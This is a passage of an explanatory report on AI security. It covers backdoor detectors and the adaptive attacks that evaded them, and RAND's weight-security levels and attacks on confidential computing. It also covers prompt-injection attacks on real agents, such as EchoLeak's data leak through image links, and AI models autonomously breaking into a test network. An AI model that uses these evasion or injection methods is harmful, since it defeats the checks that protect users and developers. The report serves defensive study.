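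The scanner depends on the trigger being a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, whatever the wording. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

Even a good scanner gives limited assurance to someone choosing a model. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public site is poisoned, and a scanner catches 88% of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 poisoned ones and 999 clean ones. A model that passed would have about a 0.012% chance of being poisoned, down from 0.1%. The scan is worth running, but an attacker who tests a poisoned model against the scanner before publishing it could evade detection much more often than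 the average of 12%.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, carried out an adaptive test, which most detectors have not undergone. The method never runs the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the original model it was fine-tuned from, and calculates how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tunes of one model amplify many of the same tokens, so the method then subtracts the average for a few clean fine-tunes and divides by their standard deviation. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

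Khilar then built attackers who tried to avoid the method. Freezing a layer means leaving its weights unchanged while training the rest.

| What the attacker did | Models in which the method named part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Froze the layers that the method reads | 12 of 14 |
| Froze them, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Froze more layers and filled them with harmless changes | 0 of 16 |
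| Trained the model to keep its score on this method low | 0 of 8 |

Avoiding detection did little to weaken the backdoor. It still worked every time in all eight models in the last row, and in at least half of those in the row above. These were small models with a made-up task, and tampering looks harder to detect in larger ones. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned fine-tuning add-ons that ranked every poisoned add-on above every clean one for models with 1.5 billion weights, but ranked only 65% of pairs correctly at 7 billion, where guessing would give 50%. Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

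### Catching or removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

A defender can also try to detect a backdoor when it is triggered. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large one accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign of a backdoor, because the small model doesn't predict the planted behaviour. In its main experiments, the method mistook at most 0.3% of triggered requests for normal ones. Most of the false alarms came from short answers. The method also requires a small model without the backdoor. If a company trains both models on the same poisoned data, they could learn the same backdoor and would then agree on the malicious text.

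Other detectors look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of the activations then distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers also knew the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites earlier work in which a simple classifier could tell, without knowledge of the trigger, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. It ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, but only in laboratory models whose makers hadn't tried to evade this check.

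Retraining on clean data may weaken a backdoor, as it did for Souly and colleagues, but a dishonest supplier can prevent this. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that anyone who builds a network can convert it into one that gives the same answers but does not change under ordinary further training.

A follow-up with a partly different team, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proves that users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without ever detecting it. A simple case gives the idea. Suppose the correct answer *f* is a linear function, so that

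f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any *r*. The user picks *r* at random, asks the model about x + r and about *r*, and subtracts. The attacker's carefully chosen *x* never reaches the model, which gets only random-looking inputs. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers reduces that further. The trick needs a task with this sort of mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one in "answer my overnight mail".

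### Model files and package worms

Some tampered models do harm before they generate any text. For years, programmers commonly saved models in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call almost any function, so opening a malicious file can run the attacker's code with the user's permissions. A newer format, safetensors, removes this danger completely because it holds only the weights and a description of their layout. The weights can still be poisoned, however, and no one can say that any defence against backdoors removes that danger completely.

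AI companies also depend on thousands of ordinary software packages written by other people. On 11 May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The packages were from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and one of them is downloaded 12.7 million times a week. The worm stole passwords and keys from the machines that build software. VentureBeat reported that within 48 hours it had spread to 172 packages in the main registries for JavaScript and Python.

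The Hacker News (2026) lists packages from the French developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI among those affected. OpenAI said the attack affected two of its employees, and that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could reach. None of these reports describes changes to a model's weights or training data, but an outsider could use stolen credentials to get the access that the undetectable constructions require.

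Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking what goes into and comes out of a model, is on the list. This is a problem for people who would rather trust outside enforcement, because a monitor built from compromised packages protects nobody. But a small monitor is still easier to verify than a model. Nobody can read 13 billion weights the way engineers can read a monitor's code, and engineers can also freeze the versions of the packages it uses, rebuild it from source and compare the results.

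### What signatures and provenance records prove

Publishers use the signatures described earlier to protect software. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of a file and signs it, so anyone can check that the file hasn't changed since someone with the publisher's key signed it. A provenance record, also signed, lists the source code and build system that produced the file. The same methods can cover a model, and its record could list the training data too.

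Every malicious package version in the May attack had a valid provenance record at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard. The attacker had taken over TanStack's real release process, which signed the attacker's files just as it signed everything else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security firm StepSecurity as explaining that such a record confirms "which pipeline produced the artifact".

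Data poisoning shows the same limit without any break-in. A developer who unknowingly trains on 250 planted documents will sign the resulting model in good faith, and every statement in its provenance record will be true. Hardware attestation, which proves what software a machine is running, has the same limit.

Records of origin are still useful. A signature stops a stranger from swapping a model file on a download site, an attack that is much easier than poisoning a training run. If someone later discovers planted documents, a good record shows which models were trained on them. A record that included the random numbers used in training, and showed that the trainer hadn't chosen them, would also block the method that Goldwasser and colleagues used in 2022. But a buyer who wants evidence about a model's behaviour has to rely on scans and tests, which can miss a backdoor designed to evade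 them.

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can limit what the model can do, as it would for a model that might be hijacked. This works well against a backdoor that sends files to a stranger, since a monitor can block the transfer. It works less well when the model can do harm through work it is permitted to do. A programming agent has to be allowed to write code, and no rule about files or network connections will stop it from leaving a flaw in that code for someone to exploit later. CaMeL would also lose part of its protection. Its planning model never reads a stranger's text, but if that model has a backdoor triggered by a phrase the user happens to type, it may produce a hostile plan, and only the policy checks would be left to block it.

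## Whether model weights can be kept from a state attacker

A digital signature can show whether someone has altered a model file, but not whether someone has copied it. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and working, so the developer may never notice. A developer that does notice still can't get the copy back. A company can cancel a stolen password because the password works only on computers the company controls. Stolen weights run on any machine with enough suitable chips, without a connection to the developer.

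In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a foreign intelligence service, yet *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) says at least one of them, and arguably both, involved one of the most capable models of its time.

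Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts them into nine categories. Four of these are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords, breaking the access control system, and getting round it, for example by finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI. The other four are reaching isolated data through wiretaps or stray signals, entering the building, tampering with suppliers, and working through people by bribery, extortion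 or getting a spy hired. The most extreme physical attacks are an armed break-in and a military takeover.

Strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak ones in another. Some attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

To judge which attackers could use which methods, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at leading AI companies. It first defined five groups of attackers by their resources, then listed the attack methods. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it likely to work soon, or if several said that secret cases existed. The experts helped score each method's feasibility for each group from 1 (low) to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic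 security. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
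| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

The growing number of layers makes sense if they are independent. A state with an even chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. But an administrator with authority over several layers can help an attacker through all of them at once, and then this calculation no longer applies.

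The scores are informed opinion, and they are least reliable for state attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The attacker groups may also be shifting, since two OpenAI models have broken into a hardened test network by themselves, though with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

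RAND defined SL5 as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require, published in March 2026 by a non-profit task force that had consulted security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. Its requirements are designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They are meant mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research without human help. Such a company may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it can give up those sales and cut the model off from the internet.

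The draft contains 43 controls from ten families in NIST's general catalogue of security measures. It deliberately covers only work that companies must start years in advance. Ten of the controls are mainly instructions to apply existing guidance on supply chains. The draft doesn't rank the controls, but most of the new protection against theft comes from a few of them.

The first is isolation. The company develops, trains and uses the protected models on a network with no connection to any outside network. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run programs there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave, so a flaw in an experiment's code doesn't give direct access to the weights.

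A hardware limit on the data leaving each enclave is meant to make stealing the weights too slow to be practical, even if every other defence fails. The chips that run the model must also protect the weights from their host computers.

The remaining controls deal with people and buildings. Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights. Staff who enter the protected areas without an escort need the highest of five levels of internal clearance, and they must still be there in pairs. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with continuous walls, no wireless devices and usually no windows. Racks that process the protected models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, so one ten-billionth of the signal's power gets out.

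Much of this can't be added later. Chip designers have to include security features before they send the final design to the factory, so AI companies must tell chip makers what they need years before they buy. Shielding is also easier to build into a wall than to add to a finished data centre. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the main case it describes, automated researchers, which it says OpenAI expects to have by 2028.

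Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also question whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its buildings, as their draft allows. The draft requires companies to screen all incoming data for poisoned examples and other attacks, but they say no existing method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A state might therefore be able to plant a backdoor in a model even if it couldn't steal the weights.

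### Slowing the weights down

Limiting outgoing data works because a model is much larger than most of what it writes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it out is

time = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ rate.

If outgoing traffic is limited to 10 megabits a second, slower than an ordinary home connection, copying out a terabyte of model weights takes 9.3 days. At 100 kilobits a second it takes about 2.5 years, by which time the model may be out of date. A thief who used only a tenth of that bandwidth to avoid attention would need 25 years. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker who had taken over the enclave's software could turn off a software limit.

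Whether such a limit is practical depends on how a company uses the model. If each token takes about 32 bits to send, 100 kilobits a second allows roughly 3,100 tokens a second, enough for about 60 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. At the same writing speed, a public service with 100,000 simultaneous users would need 160 megabits a second, and an attacker could send out the weights at that rate in 14 hours.

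This may explain part of a dispute among RAND's experts. Some said output limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others said they don't work and would badly harm legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first group for a model kept for internal research and the second for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the output that counts towards the limit, such as removing the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave, but they haven't chosen a number for the limit.

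An attacker can also shorten the time needed to steal the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte usually lowers a model's quality somewhat but cuts the time from 2.5 years to 15 months. If a company keeps copies in ten enclaves, each with its own limit, an attacker inside all of them could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in three months, or in about six weeks using both methods. The company therefore has to set a single limit for all its enclaves combined.

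A limit on network transfers does not stop someone from walking out with the file. A trillion bytes fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The standard requires companies to use encrypted drives for any transfer above the limit, including transfers between their own enclaves, so some people will have a good reason to carry the weights. A low network limit makes those people more valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

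### Confidential computing and its attackers

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing tries to ensure that this happens only inside a protected part of the chip. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
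3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the approved software.
5. If both are right, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.

Someone with full control of the rest of the machine should then see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

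This protection depends on the chip's keys staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys more than once. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. The attack read memory that Intel's SGX was supposed to protect, including keys used to sign fingerprints. Intel responded by updating its processors.

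Another kind of attack requires physical access to the machine. In October 2025 a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The team used this to recover signing keys from an up-to-date Intel machine. With those keys an attacker can sign a false claim that the weights will run in protected hardware, including NVIDIA's AI chips.

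Intel and AMD, whose processors were also affected, replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That answer is reasonable for a customer who worries about internet hackers and trusts the data centre's guards, but much less reassuring for one defending against a state, which could bribe a technician or intercept a server during delivery.

Thiergart and colleagues also find that memory protection and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who compromises that processor may be able to reach the weights. They want the AI chip to control its own memory and to resist physical tampering. They also worry that an attacker could leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. One research design addresses this by having the chip accept operations only in an approved order.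 Another approach merges operations into larger programs that engineers have checked for leaks. Nobody yet knows whether either is practical for the full range of training and research.

Dedicated hardware might protect weights better than a general-purpose AI chip. RAND recommends developing something like the tamper-resistant boxes banks use for encryption keys, but with an interface designed for AI. The box would accept questions and return answers, with no command for reading out the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes such hardware for national security work where ordinary confidential computing isn't strong enough.

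Weights are also at risk when they travel between buildings. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agency and its partners didn't see an immediate, widespread threat, but the agency said that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A state that recorded encrypted weights in transit might be able to decrypt them years later. The model would probably be obsolete by then, but any dangerous knowledge in it might not be. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, which protects against a flaw in one supplier's product but not against a flaw in an encryption method that both use.

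### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* left this problem aside, partly because an engineer can carry a model's architecture in their head. RAND returned to it in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), which considers techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a glance at someone's screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

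A limit on outgoing data is useless here, because a 10-kilobyte description would leave an enclave in less than a second at 100 kilobits a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights and propose five levels of protection, matched to the same five groups of attackers. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. The lower levels mostly extend normal company practice. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

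Those restrictions would hurt the research they are meant to protect, because researchers make progress partly by hearing about each other's results. RAND leaves companies to decide which insights are worth restricting. That decision also depends on who the likely attacker is. A state with plenty of chips and good engineers could use a stolen training method to build its own models, so a company that protects only its weights may still lose much of its lead to such a state. A state with few chips would gain more from stealing finished weights.

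### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy part of what a model does by using it as a customer, without breaking into anything. There are two ways to do this, with very different results.

Extraction tries to recover the actual weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list *h* of *d* internal numbers by a large table of weights *W* to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

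z = W h.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *z* is a list of 100,000 scores, but they are all computed from only *d* numbers, perhaps a few thousand. Someone who collects enough of these lists can find *d* by counting how many are linearly independent. The same lists also reveal *W*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20, and found that *d* was 1,024 for one and 2,048 for the other. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack recovered only one of each model's many layers, and nobody has published a way to extract a whole large language model like this.

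Distillation copies a model without using its weights, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of doing this to Claude, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 allegedly fraudulent accounts made nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

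These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but it is harder to establish who was behind the accounts and how much the answers improved a rival's model. If the average reply was 1,000 tokens long, the Alibaba-linked accounts collected about 150 billion tokens, which would be far too little to train a leading model from scratch but a lot for improving an existing one.

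Stealing a model's weights would give a state all of the model's abilities immediately, whereas distilling a copy from the model's answers requires a capable starting model and the computing power to train it. The copy may miss abilities that nobody asked about, and it can't learn from reasoning that the developer keeps hidden. Because it doesn't contain the original's weights, an attacker can't use it to search the original directly for weaknesses, although attacks found on one model sometimes work on another.

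For a commercial rival, though, an imperfect copy may be good enough, and the defences against theft do little to prevent one. Even if a company keeps its weights in a perfect enclave, a rival can buy the model's answers and use them to make a copy. RAND's measures include limiting how many requests one account can make, but a rival using 3,500 accounts can largely get round that limit. Companies can also check customers' identities more strictly or hold back their best models. The SL5 standard protects a model's answers as well as its weights, but it does so by ruling out public customers.

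### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on RAND's scale. The story, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), also described the companies' systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's.

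At level three, a company should be able to stop most criminal groups and dishonest employees. A company just below that level can't count on doing even that, and neither reaching level three nor narrowly missing it gives much confidence that a company could stop a state. EconoTimes doesn't identify the reviewers or say which measures were missing, so the shortfall could be as small as one minor control or as serious as too many people having access to the weights. A level is a judgement about a whole organisation, and RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance.

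The result isn't surprising, since companies that sell access to their models have to keep them connected to the internet. RAND said in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, so both companies know what a higher level would involve, but contributing didn't commit either of them to building it.

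### Whether any file in use can be safe from a state

The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation have a strong case. A model is useful only when a chip decrypts and runs it, and people have to design, install and repair that chip. A state can put pressure on those people's families, plant its own engineers years in advance, or secretly alter equipment before delivery. A company is even more exposed if its own government wants the weights, because that government can send soldiers or a court order.

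Security can be worth paying for even if it doesn't make theft impossible. If a new model is obsolete after 18 months, defences that delay a thief for two years provide most of the benefit of preventing the theft. Defences also help if they force a state to take risks that may expose its spies, or to use a rare and expensive method that it can't use against every company. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "safe" means that nobody could ever steal the weights or that stealing them wouldn't be worth it to the attacker. Nobody can promise the first. The second is plausible for an isolated model with a low output limit, but not for the connected systems that companies run today.

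Companies could learn more about which defences work from a deliberate attack than from experience alone, because a skilled attacker may steal a model without the developer noticing. A company could build a full enclave, put in it a decoy the size of a real model, and invite a government's offensive hackers to try to steal it over a year or two. The hackers would need permission to use undisclosed software flaws, tamper with deliveries and approach staff, under rules that protected the staff. Running the same attack against an SL3 system would show how much the enclave's extra isolation helps. The useful results would be how much of the decoy the hackers got out, how long they took, how much they spent and whether anyone noticed.

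A successful theft would show which assumption had failed. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, since an intelligence agency might not use its best methods in a test, and a foreign agency might have better ones. But it would still be much better evidence than a list of controls that a company says it follows. RAND's SL4 already includes attempts by the company to steal its own weights, so developers could start on a smaller scale without waiting for new chips or buildings.

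## Whether break-ins exploit unknown flaws or known ones left open

Inviting hackers to steal a decoy would test one company's defences under controlled conditions. Attacks that outsiders have already demonstrated are messier evidence, but they are directly relevant to whether breaches happen because no technique exists to prevent them or because nobody used the one that does.

A new flaw can belong to a well-known type. Every new SQL injection bug is an example, since prepared statements have long prevented such bugs. The important question about an incident is therefore whether a known, practical precaution would have stopped it, even if nobody knew about the specific bug.

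### Eleven attacks on real agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, all of which used hostile text that a model read. In the paper's table, all eleven violate secure information flow, six violate least privilege, three violate complete mediation, and two violate the tamper resistance of the trusted computing base. Two also involve the "human weak link", the principle that designers should allow for people who misread a warning or choose a bad setting.

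The table below leaves out information flow because every attack violated it. The last column gives an ordinary precaution that would have interrupted each attack as demonstrated. The paper suggests most of these precautions.

| Product | What the attack did | Other principles violated | Known precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link, which the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation | Remove invisible characters from links |
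| Devin, a coding agent (exposed ports) | Put the agent's whole file system online | Least privilege | Limit which network ports it can open |
| ChatGPT's Mac app | Planted a memory that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance | Load no images from unknown servers |
| Amp, a coding agent | Changed the agent's own settings so that it ran the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance | Stop the agent from editing its settings |
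| DeepSeek | Ran a script that took over the user's account | Complete mediation | Display the model's output as text and never run it |
| Command-line tools | Printed hidden codes that the terminal carried out | Complete mediation | Remove control codes from output |
| Claude Code | Leaked keys through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege | Require approval for that command |
| Devin (secret leaks) | Leaked keys through web requests | Least privilege | Block unknown servers by default |
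| Cursor, a code editor | Leaked keys from the developer's computer | Least privilege | Confine the agent to the project's files |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from one site to the attacker's page | Human weak link | Ask before moving data between sites |
| Computer-use agents | Pasted a malicious command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link | Ask before pasting from the web into a terminal |

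The paper's descriptions don't always match its table. For example, its account of the Cursor attack adds complete mediation and tamper resistance.

The first seven precautions would barely inconvenience users, although the paper warns that which ports are safe for Devin might depend on the task. The last four would restrict things people want the agents to do. A coding agent often has to download software from servers its user never named, and much of Operator's purpose is to move information between websites. The paper argues against asking the user to confirm every step, because many users lack the patience or the expertise to judge. It favors tracking where the data came from, which remains an open problem.

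The reasons for the missing precautions also differ. Anthropic exempted the Claude Code command by mistake. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had turned off its approval requests, which people do because the requests are tiresome.

Seven out of eleven is weak evidence about attacks in general. The cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's position, and ten of them come from Johann Rehberger's blog, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. Even if the eleven were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. According to the paper, known security mechanisms should prevent a large fraction of such attacks, but only once researchers solve problems such as writing a correct policy for each new task.

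### One route closed and the next left open

Blocking a demonstrated attack is also much easier than blocking its next version. The 2024 Copilot attack in the table required the user to click a link. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on the same product that required no click. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve the email along with private documents, follow the instructions, and send private data out through the web address of an image, as in Bargury's attack through a shared document.

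The attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions, but the email was worded as if for its human reader and didn't mention an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

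Nobody could have guaranteed that the classifier would recognise the email, so that part of the failure was a research problem. But the link filter and the list of approved addresses were ordinary code, and Rehberger had already shown that attackers could use links and images to extract data. Microsoft could have stopped EchoLeak by not loading images in answers that draw on private files. This would have made some useful answers worse, but it would have worked without recognising the attack.

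### Old mistakes in new products

Some recent flaws in AI products have little to do with AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

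Browsers already mark whether each click came from a person or a script, so a known check would have stopped the forgery as described. Another of the four July attacks poisoned an agent's memory, nearly two years after Rehberger did the same to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a flaw much like SQL injection. The security firm BeyondTrust found that an attacker could hide a command in the name of a GitHub branch, which is a separate line of work on a project's code. Codex passed the name to a command line, which ran the hidden command and gave the attacker a token for the user's GitHub account. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* says OpenAI issued a fix on 22 January 2026, and eight days later added further protection and limited what the tokens could reach. OpenAI also rated the flaw critical. It repaired the flaw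 with methods programmers have used for decades. According to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*, the repair combined stricter checks on input with shell escaping, which makes a command line treat special characters as plain text.

Contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, found two more flaws, both in OpenAI's Codex. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes how a malicious page or file could run code on a user's computer because Codex didn't properly check its configuration settings. A second notice from the same day, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), describes a similar result from opening a malicious folder. OpenAI has fixed both flaws. They were new, but they resemble the Amp and terminal attacks in the table, which Rehberger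 had published in 2025 and 2024, so a developer who had read about those attacks would have known where to look for such bugs.

### How Hacktron got into OpenAI

On 18 September 2026 the security firm Hacktron announced that it had broken into OpenAI's internal systems in July with help from Claude. Three researchers in India did the work under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they also hoped to get access to a more capable OpenAI cyber model with fewer restrictions.

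The researchers got in through OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on third-party software called Discourse. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that Discourse processed uploaded pictures with an outdated image library. A doctored profile picture let the researchers run their own code on the forum's server.

Taking over the help forum exposed more than it should have, because people signed in with their OpenAI accounts and the tokens that showed they were logged in also gave access outside the forum. Hacktron could use them to enter the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees. One employee's account was connected to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. The researchers submitted a harmless proposed change there as proof, then stopped and reported the flaws. They say they didn't study or download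 the source code, and none of these reports describes access to model weights.

The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8, which found the flaw but couldn't exploit it reliably. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that Opus 5 came out the same night and produced a working attack in about three hours. The whole intrusion took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers, told CBS News that it would have taken him two to three months alone. That is his own guess, and his start-up, Hacktron, has reason to make the story impressive. Tom's Hardware adds that Hacktron used a version of Claude with some cyber restrictions relaxed for authorised researchers, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same help.

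OpenAI fixed the flaw within about 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. It told CNA that it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions.

Existing kinds of defence could have handled every step of this intrusion. Keeping the image library up to date would probably have kept the attackers out, and a token that worked only on the forum would have limited the damage even if they had got in. The quick repair suggests that OpenAI cared about the problem once it knew. OpenAI didn't explain in its statement why the tokens had given such broad access, though convenience is a likely reason, since people needed only one login for everything.

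The library is a harder problem for OpenAI to solve alone. Hacktron said many companies' products contain the same flaw, including Slack's and Meta's. A company may not know which version of an image library its forum supplier uses. Pedhapati said an attacker who finds nothing in OpenAI's own code "can go one step down".

### A network with no planted way in

People directed Hacktron's attack and did much of it by hand. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether a model could break into a hardened company network by itself. The simulated network, called Zero Energy, had gone through a security design review and had no route deliberately planted for an attacker, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

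Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The American security company SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company in the test does sensitive commercial research and divides its Windows accounts and machines into corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security lists protections that include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity.

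Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details. It had to recover the stored form of the administrator's password for the research section.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

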